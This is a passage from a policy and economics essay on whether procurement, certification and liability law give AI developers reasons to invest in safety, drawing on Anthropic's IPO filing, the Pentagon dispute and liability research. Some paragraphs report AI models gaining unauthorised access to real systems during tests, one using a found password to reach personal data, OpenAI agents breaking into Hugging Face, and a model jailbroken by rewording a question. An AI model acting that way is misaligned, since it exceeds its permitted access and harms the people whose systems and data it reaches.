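In this process, the buyer can treat safety as a pass-or-fail condition or as a score to weigh against other scores. Suppose supplier A gets 9 out of 10 for performance and 6 for safety, while supplier B gets 8 for performance and 9 for safety, and both ask the same price. If the buyer only requires a safety score of at least 6, both pass and A wins on performance. A would gain nothing by improving its safety score from 6 to 8. If the buyer instead adds up weighted scores for performance and safety, B wins only if safety makes up more than a quarter of the total weight. Safety is therefore a must-be quality under a pass mark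 and a performance quality under weighted scoring.

Companies may also apply the pass mark to the supplier rather than to each new model. Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm, found that within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Companies that repeated a full security review for every model could hardly have switched so fast. Yet a new model can be more or less likely than the last to deceive people or exceed its authority, even if the supplier handles data the same way.

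### How buyers rank safety

Menlo Ventures has asked companies twice what makes them change models, and safety did much worse the second time. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, quotes the 2024 results, and heise's *Changing of the guard*, a German news report, gives those from mid-2025.

| Reason for changing | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 42% | 61% |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Security and safety (2024) or security and compliance (2025) | 46% | 22% |

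The wording changed between the surveys, which may explain part of the drop, since "compliance" suggests paperwork more than "safety" does. The three figures for 2024 are also too close together to rank. The later survey, reported in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), covered just over 150 technical leaders who build products with AI at startups and large companies. A company's lawyers or security staff might have ranked the reasons differently.

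Only 11% of the companies, or about 17, had changed vendors in the previous year, while 23% had not switched models and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Such upgrades would make performance look important, because a vendor's data protection does not usually change with the model.

Companies would also be unlikely to give safety as a reason for switching if it is a minimum standard that every supplier on the shortlist has already met. The 22% is therefore a poor measure of how many companies would refuse an insecure product, and a better one of how many see a difference in security or compliance large enough to act on. That would suggest safety still wins some sales.

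These surveys come from investors with a stake in the answers. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and its 2025 survey put Anthropic ahead in the corporate market, with about a third of it against 25% for OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 CIOs of very large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI, and it put OpenAI ahead. According to The Decoder, 78% of those companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Neither firm has published a result unfavorable to its own investment, though the samples differ enough to explain much of the disagreement, since startups that write software are more likely to prefer Claude than a large manufacturer is.

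### What contracts cover

A buyer that cannot judge safety may still be able to make the seller pay for failures. The usual tool is an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses from a particular kind of claim. In their 2025 standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised, with exceptions, to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright. For most other losses, each company capped its liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months.

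Suppose a travel company pays a provider $200,000 a year, and the provider's model gives customers wrong advice that costs the company $3 million. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, the company can recover at most $200,000, about 7% of its loss. The provider may also lose future sales, but the contract alone gives it little reason to spend money on preventing the error.

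Large buyers can negotiate better terms. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI service providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep sales up. Buyers worried about copyright also got protection in the standard terms, which suggests that providers will accept a risk when enough customers make it a condition of buying. Atonement Licensing considers the largest mistake in AI buying to be committing to one supplier for its capability without working out what the contract terms could cost. The firm sells advice on such contracts, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the warning fits the example above, where the cap leaves the travel company with a loss fourteen times its annual bill.

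Buyers' rights to inspect a supplier and to be told about its failures come partly from law. The EU's data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a client to allow audits and to tell the client about a data breach without undue delay. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to write rights of access and audit into contracts for technology that supports their critical functions. Buyers often accept an outside auditor's report instead of sending their own inspectors.

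These rights mainly protect data and continuity of service. Data protection law does not require a provider to tell its customers if it finds in its own tests that a model deceives its overseers. A buyer who wants to be told has to get that written into the contract, and buyers who take safety for granted are unlikely to think of it.

### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

The best testimony that safety attracts customers comes from Salesforce, an American software company. Nick Johnston, who manages its technology partnerships, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. Those customers had their own money and legal duties at stake. But Johnston works for an Anthropic partner, and he did not say how many customers asked or how much they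 spent.

Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. She said this should not be a big difference between suppliers but currently is, and that for Anthropic it has "always been table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement. In Kano's terms, she was describing a must-be quality that some sellers don't yet provide.

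Kahn's other examples support the rival explanation, that companies choose Claude because it does their work better.

- Figma, which makes design software, picked Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, because it was consistently good at writing code. It kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features.
- IBM liked how Claude worked with its own coding data, particularly in old languages such as COBOL, which banks still use.
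- Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office assistant, then adopted Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

Microsoft's choice is the most telling of the three, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and had a financial reason to stay.

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its sale of shares on 26 October 2026. In it, Anthropic says businesses choose Claude because it designed the model to follow written rules about safety and honesty, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. But Anthropic also told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so these statements deserve more weight than a conference talk. The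 two statements are compatible if buyers want the most capable model among those they consider safe.

According to the prospectus, about 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 a year, while office workers who use Claude's corporate version for things other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month each on average. Most of the spending in a large account therefore probably comes from programmers and from products that companies build on Claude. This fits the coding explanation but doesn't prove it, because coding agents run for hours and use far more computing power than a person asking questions, so they would dominate spending even if customers had chosen Claude for its safety.

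In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analysis for the investment data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) attributed Anthropic's position in July to the cost of finished work. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 had one of the highest prices per unit of text, but it completed a typical business task to a fixed standard for about $2.56, and Rolfes judged it the best model for the money. Reliability helps lower the cost of finished work because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer attempts. Buyers who compare models on that cost therefore reward reliability, which is one part of safety, even if they don't call it safety.

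Anthropic's revenue over the year also suggests that buyers are paying for capability. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and, since Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about $4.7 billion for the first. Corporate buyers do not seem to have minded much when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause and the government labelled it a security risk, since revenue in the next quarter rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

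Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker than those of OpenAI and others. He says people disliked several of them, including the Opus 4.8 that Rolfes praised. He also mentions data retention problems with another model, Fable, and a possible summer lull. If customers cared about how long Anthropic kept their data, it may have lost sales over an issue covered in the security questionnaire. The pause promise concerned catastrophes, which corporate buyers rarely ask about, so their indifference to it is weak evidence about whether they pay for confidentiality.

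Better data could separate the two explanations.

| Comparison | If safety wins customers | If capability wins customers |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and hospitals against other firms doing the same office work | Claude has a larger share in banks and hospitals | Claude has a similar share in both |
| Before and after a rival overtakes Claude at coding | Most customers stay | Customers move their coding work |
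| Before and after a provider leaks customers' data | Customers leave | Most customers stay |
| The same model with and without an extra safeguard, at different prices | Many customers pay for the safeguard | Few do |

The most useful evidence would be the scores buyers gave each bidder in tenders Anthropic won and lost. With enough of these scores, a researcher could estimate how much an extra point for safety raised the chance of winning when performance and price were the same. Buyers and providers have the scores but little reason to publish them. On present evidence, capability explains most of Anthropic's corporate sales, and in regulated industries security helps it reach the shortlist and sometimes win.

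The list of risks in Anthropic's S-1 filing shows where the company expects safety to affect its profits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages and includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warned that its models might become capable faster than it could develop safety measures for them. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and saw an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

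The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its products are. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote very little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. A prospectus is for people buying shares, so harm to outsiders belongs in it only to the extent that it might cost shareholders money.

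Anthropic has a legal reason to consider outsiders, regardless of what its customers want. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. If Anthropic spends more on safety than its customers would pay for, this duty and its founders' beliefs may explain why.

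### Certificates and scorecards

Crash-test ratings helped car buyers reward safety by making it easy to compare. Several organisations now offer something similar for AI.

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, a few weeks after Amazon's cloud business did. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents and so profits if buyers ask for its certificate. The AI Safety Index gives developers letter grades and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

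| | What assessors examine | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | An organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk | How often a particular model fails, and how dangerous it is |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent's security, reliability and resistance to misuse, with technical tests | Models that the provider has not released or uses only internally |
| AI Safety Index | A developer's policies and conduct, including its plans for catastrophic risk | How well a product will work in the buyer's own business |

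A buyer can use an ISO 42001 certificate to exclude careless suppliers, but not to choose between two suppliers that both have one. Two certified companies may also accept very different levels of risk, because each sets many of its own targets. AIUC-1 is more like a crash test, because assessors try to make the AI agent fail. Its requirements include measures against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, so buyers who insist on the certificate for their own benefit also give other people some protection.

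The Safety Index is the only one of the three that ranks developers, but it barely separates the leaders. In December 2025 the institute gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of highly advanced AI. The index gave corporate buyers no reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, so it can't explain Anthropic's gains.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these has changed what companies buy. Researchers could compare the sales of agents before and after certification with those of similar uncertified agents, as others did with restaurants and hygiene cards. So far the evidence is only indirect. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (September 2026), the Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advised companies to add an independent assessment to their procurement process, which suggests that most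 don't already do this.

### Buying as a form of regulation

Tomei and colleagues argue that procurement can do some of the work of regulation, alongside insurance, audits and investors' own checks. They start from the observation that large companies hesitate to use AI because they can't measure its risks. A seller that reduces this uncertainty should therefore win customers, and a standard set of requirements would make it easier for every buyer to demand the same evidence. They express the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

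risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return might vary, and λ is the buyer's dislike of risk. Suppose one AI system should earn a bank $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $4 million, and a safer one $9 million with a standard deviation of $1 million. If λ is 0.5, the first is worth $8 million to the bank and the second $8.5 million, so the bank buys the safer one. If λ is 0.2, the values are $9.2 million and $8.8 million, and it buys the riskier one. Tomei and colleagues think λ falls when companies get carried away by excitement about AI.

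The formula counts harm to outsiders only if it costs the buyer money. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that markets alone can protect society. The standard deviation is also an awkward measure of danger, because an unexpectedly good year increases it, while an extremely unlikely disaster barely changes it.

Their example of procurement is NASA's Apollo programme. In 1963 the computer for the Apollo spacecraft used about 60% of the integrated circuits produced in the United States, so chipmakers had a strong reason to meet NASA's demands for reliability. No government is that dominant a customer for AI. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense was worth up to $200 million, just over 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026.

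Governments can set requirements that private buyers would not think of. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and to avoid depending on one supplier. For uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it required agencies to test the system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep humans in charge. These rules protect people who have no say in the purchase, such as those applying for benefits.

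Later federal rules had a different focus. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. In December, the budget office told agencies to put this requirement in their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents describing their models and permitted uses. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed contract terms allowing agencies to use AI for any lawful purpose, which would make it hard for suppliers to enforce their own limits.

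California, by contrast, requires companies bidding for state contracts to disclose whether they will use generative AI, so that officials can assess the risk. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told officials to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations.

In the EU, a group supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, most recently updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, documentation, human oversight and the buyer's right to an audit. The clauses are voluntary, and a town council may lack the staff to check what a supplier sends it. Still, a council that adopts them asks for more evidence about harm to citizens than a private company normally would.

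### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military was one of Anthropic's most prominent customers until it came to see the company's limits on how Claude could be used as a reason not to buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded similar contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

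The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use lawful tools, and that a private supplier should have no veto. Officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans, which the law already restricts, and could not stop during an operation to ask a company's permission. Dario Amodei replied that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with the data on people's movements and contacts that the government may legally buy.

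A cautious army might itself want the restriction on autonomous weapons, because an unreliable weapon could kill the soldiers who use it. The limit on surveillance mainly protects citizens who take no part in the purchase. The Pentagon rejected both, so it seems to have objected more to a supplier having the power to set limits than to the limits themselves. OpenAI's claim that its own contract contained the same safeguards would, if true, support this reading.

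On 27 February Trump announced that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Governments normally apply that label to suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for spying or sabotage. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

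In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

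The appeals court's reasoning could matter to any developer that keeps control of its models after selling access to them. A provider that can update a model or block a dangerous request can protect outsiders from its customers, but that control also means customers can't be sure the model will do what they want. The California court focused on the government's motive. A buyer may have a genuine worry about control and still break the law by punishing a supplier for criticising the buyer.

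The department said that by June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models, and that it would no longer depend on one provider (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Some companies also use several suppliers, for commercial reasons, and this makes it easier to refuse any one supplier's conditions.

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and its revenue kept growing. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned of "political backlash" over its views on safety. Anthropic therefore presents safety to investors both as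 a reason businesses buy Claude and as a reason some customers may not.

In the same month that the Pentagon reported its progress in dropping Claude, the Commerce Department decided that Anthropic's models were not restricted enough. It barred foreign nationals from using the two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable to reveal software weaknesses by rewording a question. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said rival models would reveal them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter criticising the decision. The Commerce Department was acting as a regulator, on behalf of people whom hackers might attack, while the Pentagon was a customer that wanted a model with fewer limits.

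## Does liability supply the safety that buyers do not pay for?

If a hacker uses an AI model to rob someone, the victim cannot punish the developer by cancelling a subscription, but may be able to sue. If courts make the developer pay for such losses, it has a reason to prevent them even when no buyer asks. Courts mostly apply one of two rules. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if the firm was careful, while under negligence it must pay only if it was careless.

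Suppose an AI company's product might cause an accident that costs strangers $10 million, and the company can choose between three levels of precaution.

| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of an accident each year | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Moderate | $300,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Extensive | $600,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $900,000 |

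Moderate precautions are best for society because they have the lowest total in the last column. Without liability, the company takes none, since precautions cost it money and save it nothing. Under strict liability, the company bears the full total in the last column, so it takes moderate precautions. Under negligence, a court that considers moderate precautions reasonable will award damages only if the company took fewer. Taking none would then cost the company $1 million a year in expected damages, while moderate precautions would cost it $300,000, so it again takes moderate precautions.

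Strict liability and negligence lead to different outcomes when the product should not be on sale at all. Suppose it brings a total benefit of $500,000 a year, all of it going to the company. Under strict liability the company would lose $200,000 a year, so it would withdraw the product. Under negligence it would still earn $200,000 a year and keep selling, while strangers would bear $400,000 of expected harm.

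Negligence also requires courts to know which precautions were reasonable. Engineers can tell them this for a car's brakes, but there is less agreement about precautions against an AI model deceiving its overseers. A court that relied on common practice would demand no more than the industry already does.

### When the company escapes the bill

Victims often cannot prove what harmed them. If they can prove it in only a quarter of accidents, the company in the example expects to pay $250,000 a year when it takes no precautions. Moderate precautions cost more than that, so it takes none. A court could correct this by awarding four times the harm whenever a victim succeeds, but multiplying damages doesn't help if no victim ever wins. Criminals hide their methods, and someone who loses money to a fraudster may never learn that an AI model wrote the messages, let alone whose model it was.

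A company also avoids paying for part of the harm it causes when the damages exceed its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens the incentive to take precautions more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose the company in the example has only $4 million. Under strict liability, taking no precautions costs it an expected $400,000 a year, and taking moderate ones costs $460,000 including damages, so it takes none. Under negligence, moderate precautions cost only $300,000, because a company that takes them owes no damages, so it takes them. In this example, the company takes moderate precautions under strict liability if it has more than $5 million, and under negligence if it has more than $3 million.

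This is a good argument for negligence when a small startup could do great damage, as long as courts can tell careful developers from careless ones. But neither negligence nor strict liability works for the largest harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that frontier AI should carry strict liability, as abnormally dangerous activities like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals already do. It concedes, however, that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt any developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and that nobody could sue over human extinction.

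The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. The company in an earlier example was worth $1 billion and had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. If the same weakness also had a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a minor accident, extra damages of $100 million would cost the company an expected $1 million a year. That equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, and the company could afford to pay the damages. The proposal works only if minor accidents happen first and courts can estimate the larger risk.

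Contracts can also shift the cost of harm to someone else, such as when a provider caps what it owes a deployer. An injured person outside the contract can still sue both companies, but the provider may be harder to hold liable, and the deployer may have less money than the provider to pay damages.

Such contracts would do little harm if deployers were rich and well informed. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier that making only a product's users liable for harm to others can work perfectly well. Liable users will pay more for a safer product, as informed buyers do in the simplest model of liability. But users must have enough money to pay damages, and they must be able to see how much the maker has invested in safety. Small deployers often lack the money, and even large ones have trouble seeing what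 the maker has invested.

### Does liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that letting injured customers sue does little good when a product is widely sold, as cars and drugs are. Customers already stop buying products that the news media report as dangerous, and regulators already set safety standards. The benefit of liability is only the safety it adds beyond this, and it is expensive. One national survey found that victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid, so delivering a dollar to a victim cost more than another dollar.

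Their evidence comes from three industries in which liability grew quickly.

| Product | Growth in liability | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' legal costs rose about ninefold between 1976 and 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Lawsuits over crash protection grew between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
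| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that these studies measure what happened when courts added strict liability to older claims for negligence, breach of warranty and fraud. None of them shows how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all, which is the change that Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports. Aircraft are also unusual because much of the technology that keeps a plane in the air also prevents it from crashing.

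The two sides even read the same research on cars differently. John Graham studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise that liability was not necessary for the improvement that followed in any of the five cases. Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise Graham's finding that liability contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes brought them sooner. Earlier improvements can save lives. Goldberg and Zipursky say that defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them.

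Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell demand statistical proof that lawsuits work but accept a handful of examples as proof that markets do. And they doubt that anyone can separate the effects of the three forces, because a lawsuit can uncover the documents that lead to news stories and new rules. In interviews published in 1983, executives of large firms said liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though they seldom learned from it which design to choose.

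Goldberg and Zipursky are right that this evidence can't justify abolishing liability. But lawsuits over a vaccine rose a hundredfold and the vaccine stayed the same, which suggests that more liability can achieve very little when a manufacturer has few alternative designs. AI developers have more ways to respond to a lawsuit than a vaccine maker has, because they can retrain a model, restrict what it does or monitor how people use it.

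The other premises of the case against liability are only partly true of AI. ChatGPT is widely sold and its failures are widely reported, but few users have left because of them. AI is also regulated much less strictly than drugs, which American companies must prove safe and effective before selling. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to prove that a model is safe. The premise that lawsuits are expensive probably is true of AI, since both sides may need experts to examine a model and thousands of pages of conversation.

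The argument is weaker for another reason when buyers take safety for granted. Liability raises a product's price to cover the harm the product does, which discourages people from buying dangerous products whose risks they underestimate. It also raises the price to cover lawyers' fees, which discourages people from buying products worth having. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that the second effect is larger unless buyers underestimate the risk by more than 50% or overestimate it by more than 100%. A buyer who assumes that a risky chatbot carries no risk underestimates it by 100%, so in that case the higher price does more good than harm. The calculation leaves out the legal fees themselves, which could still outweigh that benefit.

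Most importantly, the argument covers only harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger when a firm injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because they are not customers the firm could lose. By the same reasoning, the case for a right to sue is stronger for victims of AI-assisted crime than for dissatisfied subscribers.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability discouraged innovation among American manufacturers, as companies often warn it will, only when liability costs were very high. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more innovation, and at the sample average they raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%. Some of that research may have gone into avoiding lawsuits rather than preventing injuries. Cato Institute's *Does Product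 Liability Make Us Safer* raises a concern more directly relevant to AI, that courts that treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones may discourage a new product even if it is safer overall than the one it would replace. For example, a self-driving car that prevented ten ordinary crashes but caused one unusual crash could face this problem.

### Should the developer or the user pay?

Making manufacturers liable for accidents can make users less careful. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The bar applied immediately to about 65% of small aircraft, and to others as they turned 18. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses this change to study what owners and pilots do when they can no longer sue.

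A change in liability usually affects manufacturers and users at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group caused a change in accidents. Here the manufacturers had built the planes years earlier and could do little to alter them. Helland and Tabarrok could therefore compare planes of the same model on either side of the age limit, using registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003.

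*Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok, gives the main result of the version published in 2012. The end of the manufacturer's liability made a plane about 13.6% less likely to have an accident. Owners flew these planes less often, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Although they were already risking their lives, owners and pilots may have become more careful because injured passengers could no longer sue the manufacturer, which left the owner or pilot as the obvious person to blame.

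This is good evidence that liability can affect how careful users are, but the study did not test how liability affects the design of new aircraft, because it deliberately held design constant. The effect on design matters for AI because a developer that runs its model on its own computers can still correct it years after release. Ending the developer's liability would remove a reason to make those corrections.

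De Chiara and colleagues built a model of this trade-off for professionals who rely on AI, such as doctors, lawyers and architects. The professional chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a client, and the AI advises whether the risky course is suitable. Sometimes the AI hallucinates, giving a confident answer with no sound basis. The model treats a hallucinated answer as a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, and the professional can put effort into checking for them.

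Suppose an operation is worth $100,000 to a surgeon but would do $1 million of harm to one patient in five. The AI's advice is well founded 80% of the time and a coin toss otherwise. When it recommends operating, there is about a 13.5% chance that it is guessing, and operating on a guess does $100,000 more harm than good on average. If the surgeon has to pay for the harm, a check that always exposed a guess would be worth about $13,500 to her. If the developer pays and her reputation doesn't suffer, the check is worth nothing to her. But in this model the developer has a reason to make guesses rarer only if it pays, because customers cannot see how much it has invested in accuracy.

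De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should pay only when it is essential that the user checks the AI's work. Once the AI is accurate enough for checking to be unnecessary, the developer should pay, so the best rule may change as the technology improves. Until then, better technology can do harm if people stop checking too soon. The developer may also invest less in avoiding mistakes if people get better at catching them.

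A doctor who cares about her patients, or about what her colleagues think, may check an AI system's output even if the developer is liable. She may also avoid a useful system because she knows she would be tempted not to check it. A compromise is to hold the developer liable unless the professional failed to check. This gives both a reason to be careful, but a court would have to find out whether a doctor read the scan or only clicked a button saying she had.

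This analysis applies better to a surgeon than to a teenager using a chatbot for company. A teenager can't check whether the chatbot is handling a crisis well, so making the user bear the loss wouldn't improve anyone's behaviour.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. Injured people still have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the cause or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. A manufacturer can be liable for defects it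 introduces in an update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. It cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

The directive therefore addresses the problems of proof and contracts, but only for some harms. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Businesses cannot claim, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss, so a law firm that loses a case because a chatbot invented a precedent has no claim under the directive. The directive also exempts software that volunteers develop and give away outside any commercial activity. This exemption covers some open-source models, but not those a company releases as part of its business.

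Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person there cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough if the existing law leaves out software.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier to win. De Chiara and colleagues say it would have introduced a presumption of fault for operators of AI systems, covering a broad range of damage. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on national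 laws, which differ in how much a victim has to prove.

American law is developing mainly through lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character in the chatbot company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

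Adam Raine's parents make similar claims against OpenAI, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Like the case of the surgeon and the AI, this one raises the question of how to divide responsibility between developer and user, but here the user was 16. Causation is also disputed, since suicide rarely has a single cause. However, the family has his conversations with ChatGPT, which is far more evidence than most victims of AI-assisted crime will have.

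Other lawsuits have followed, including those brought by seven families against AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Developers may still have a defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues consider it unclear whether this protection covers text that a chatbot makes up, which draws on other people's writing but was not written by another person.

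California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit is a rare attempt to make a developer pay for endangering people other than its users. A state can bring such a case even when no individual has lost enough to make suing worthwhile.

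California's legislature has moved away from liability. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, described SB 1047 as "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 as more about transparency, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A separate law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in court that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously.

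Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law and stop developers from using contracts to avoid that liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. The professional would remain responsible, which is justified in De Chiara and colleagues' model only while human checking remains essential. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress has not passed it by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

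### Can insurers make AI safer?

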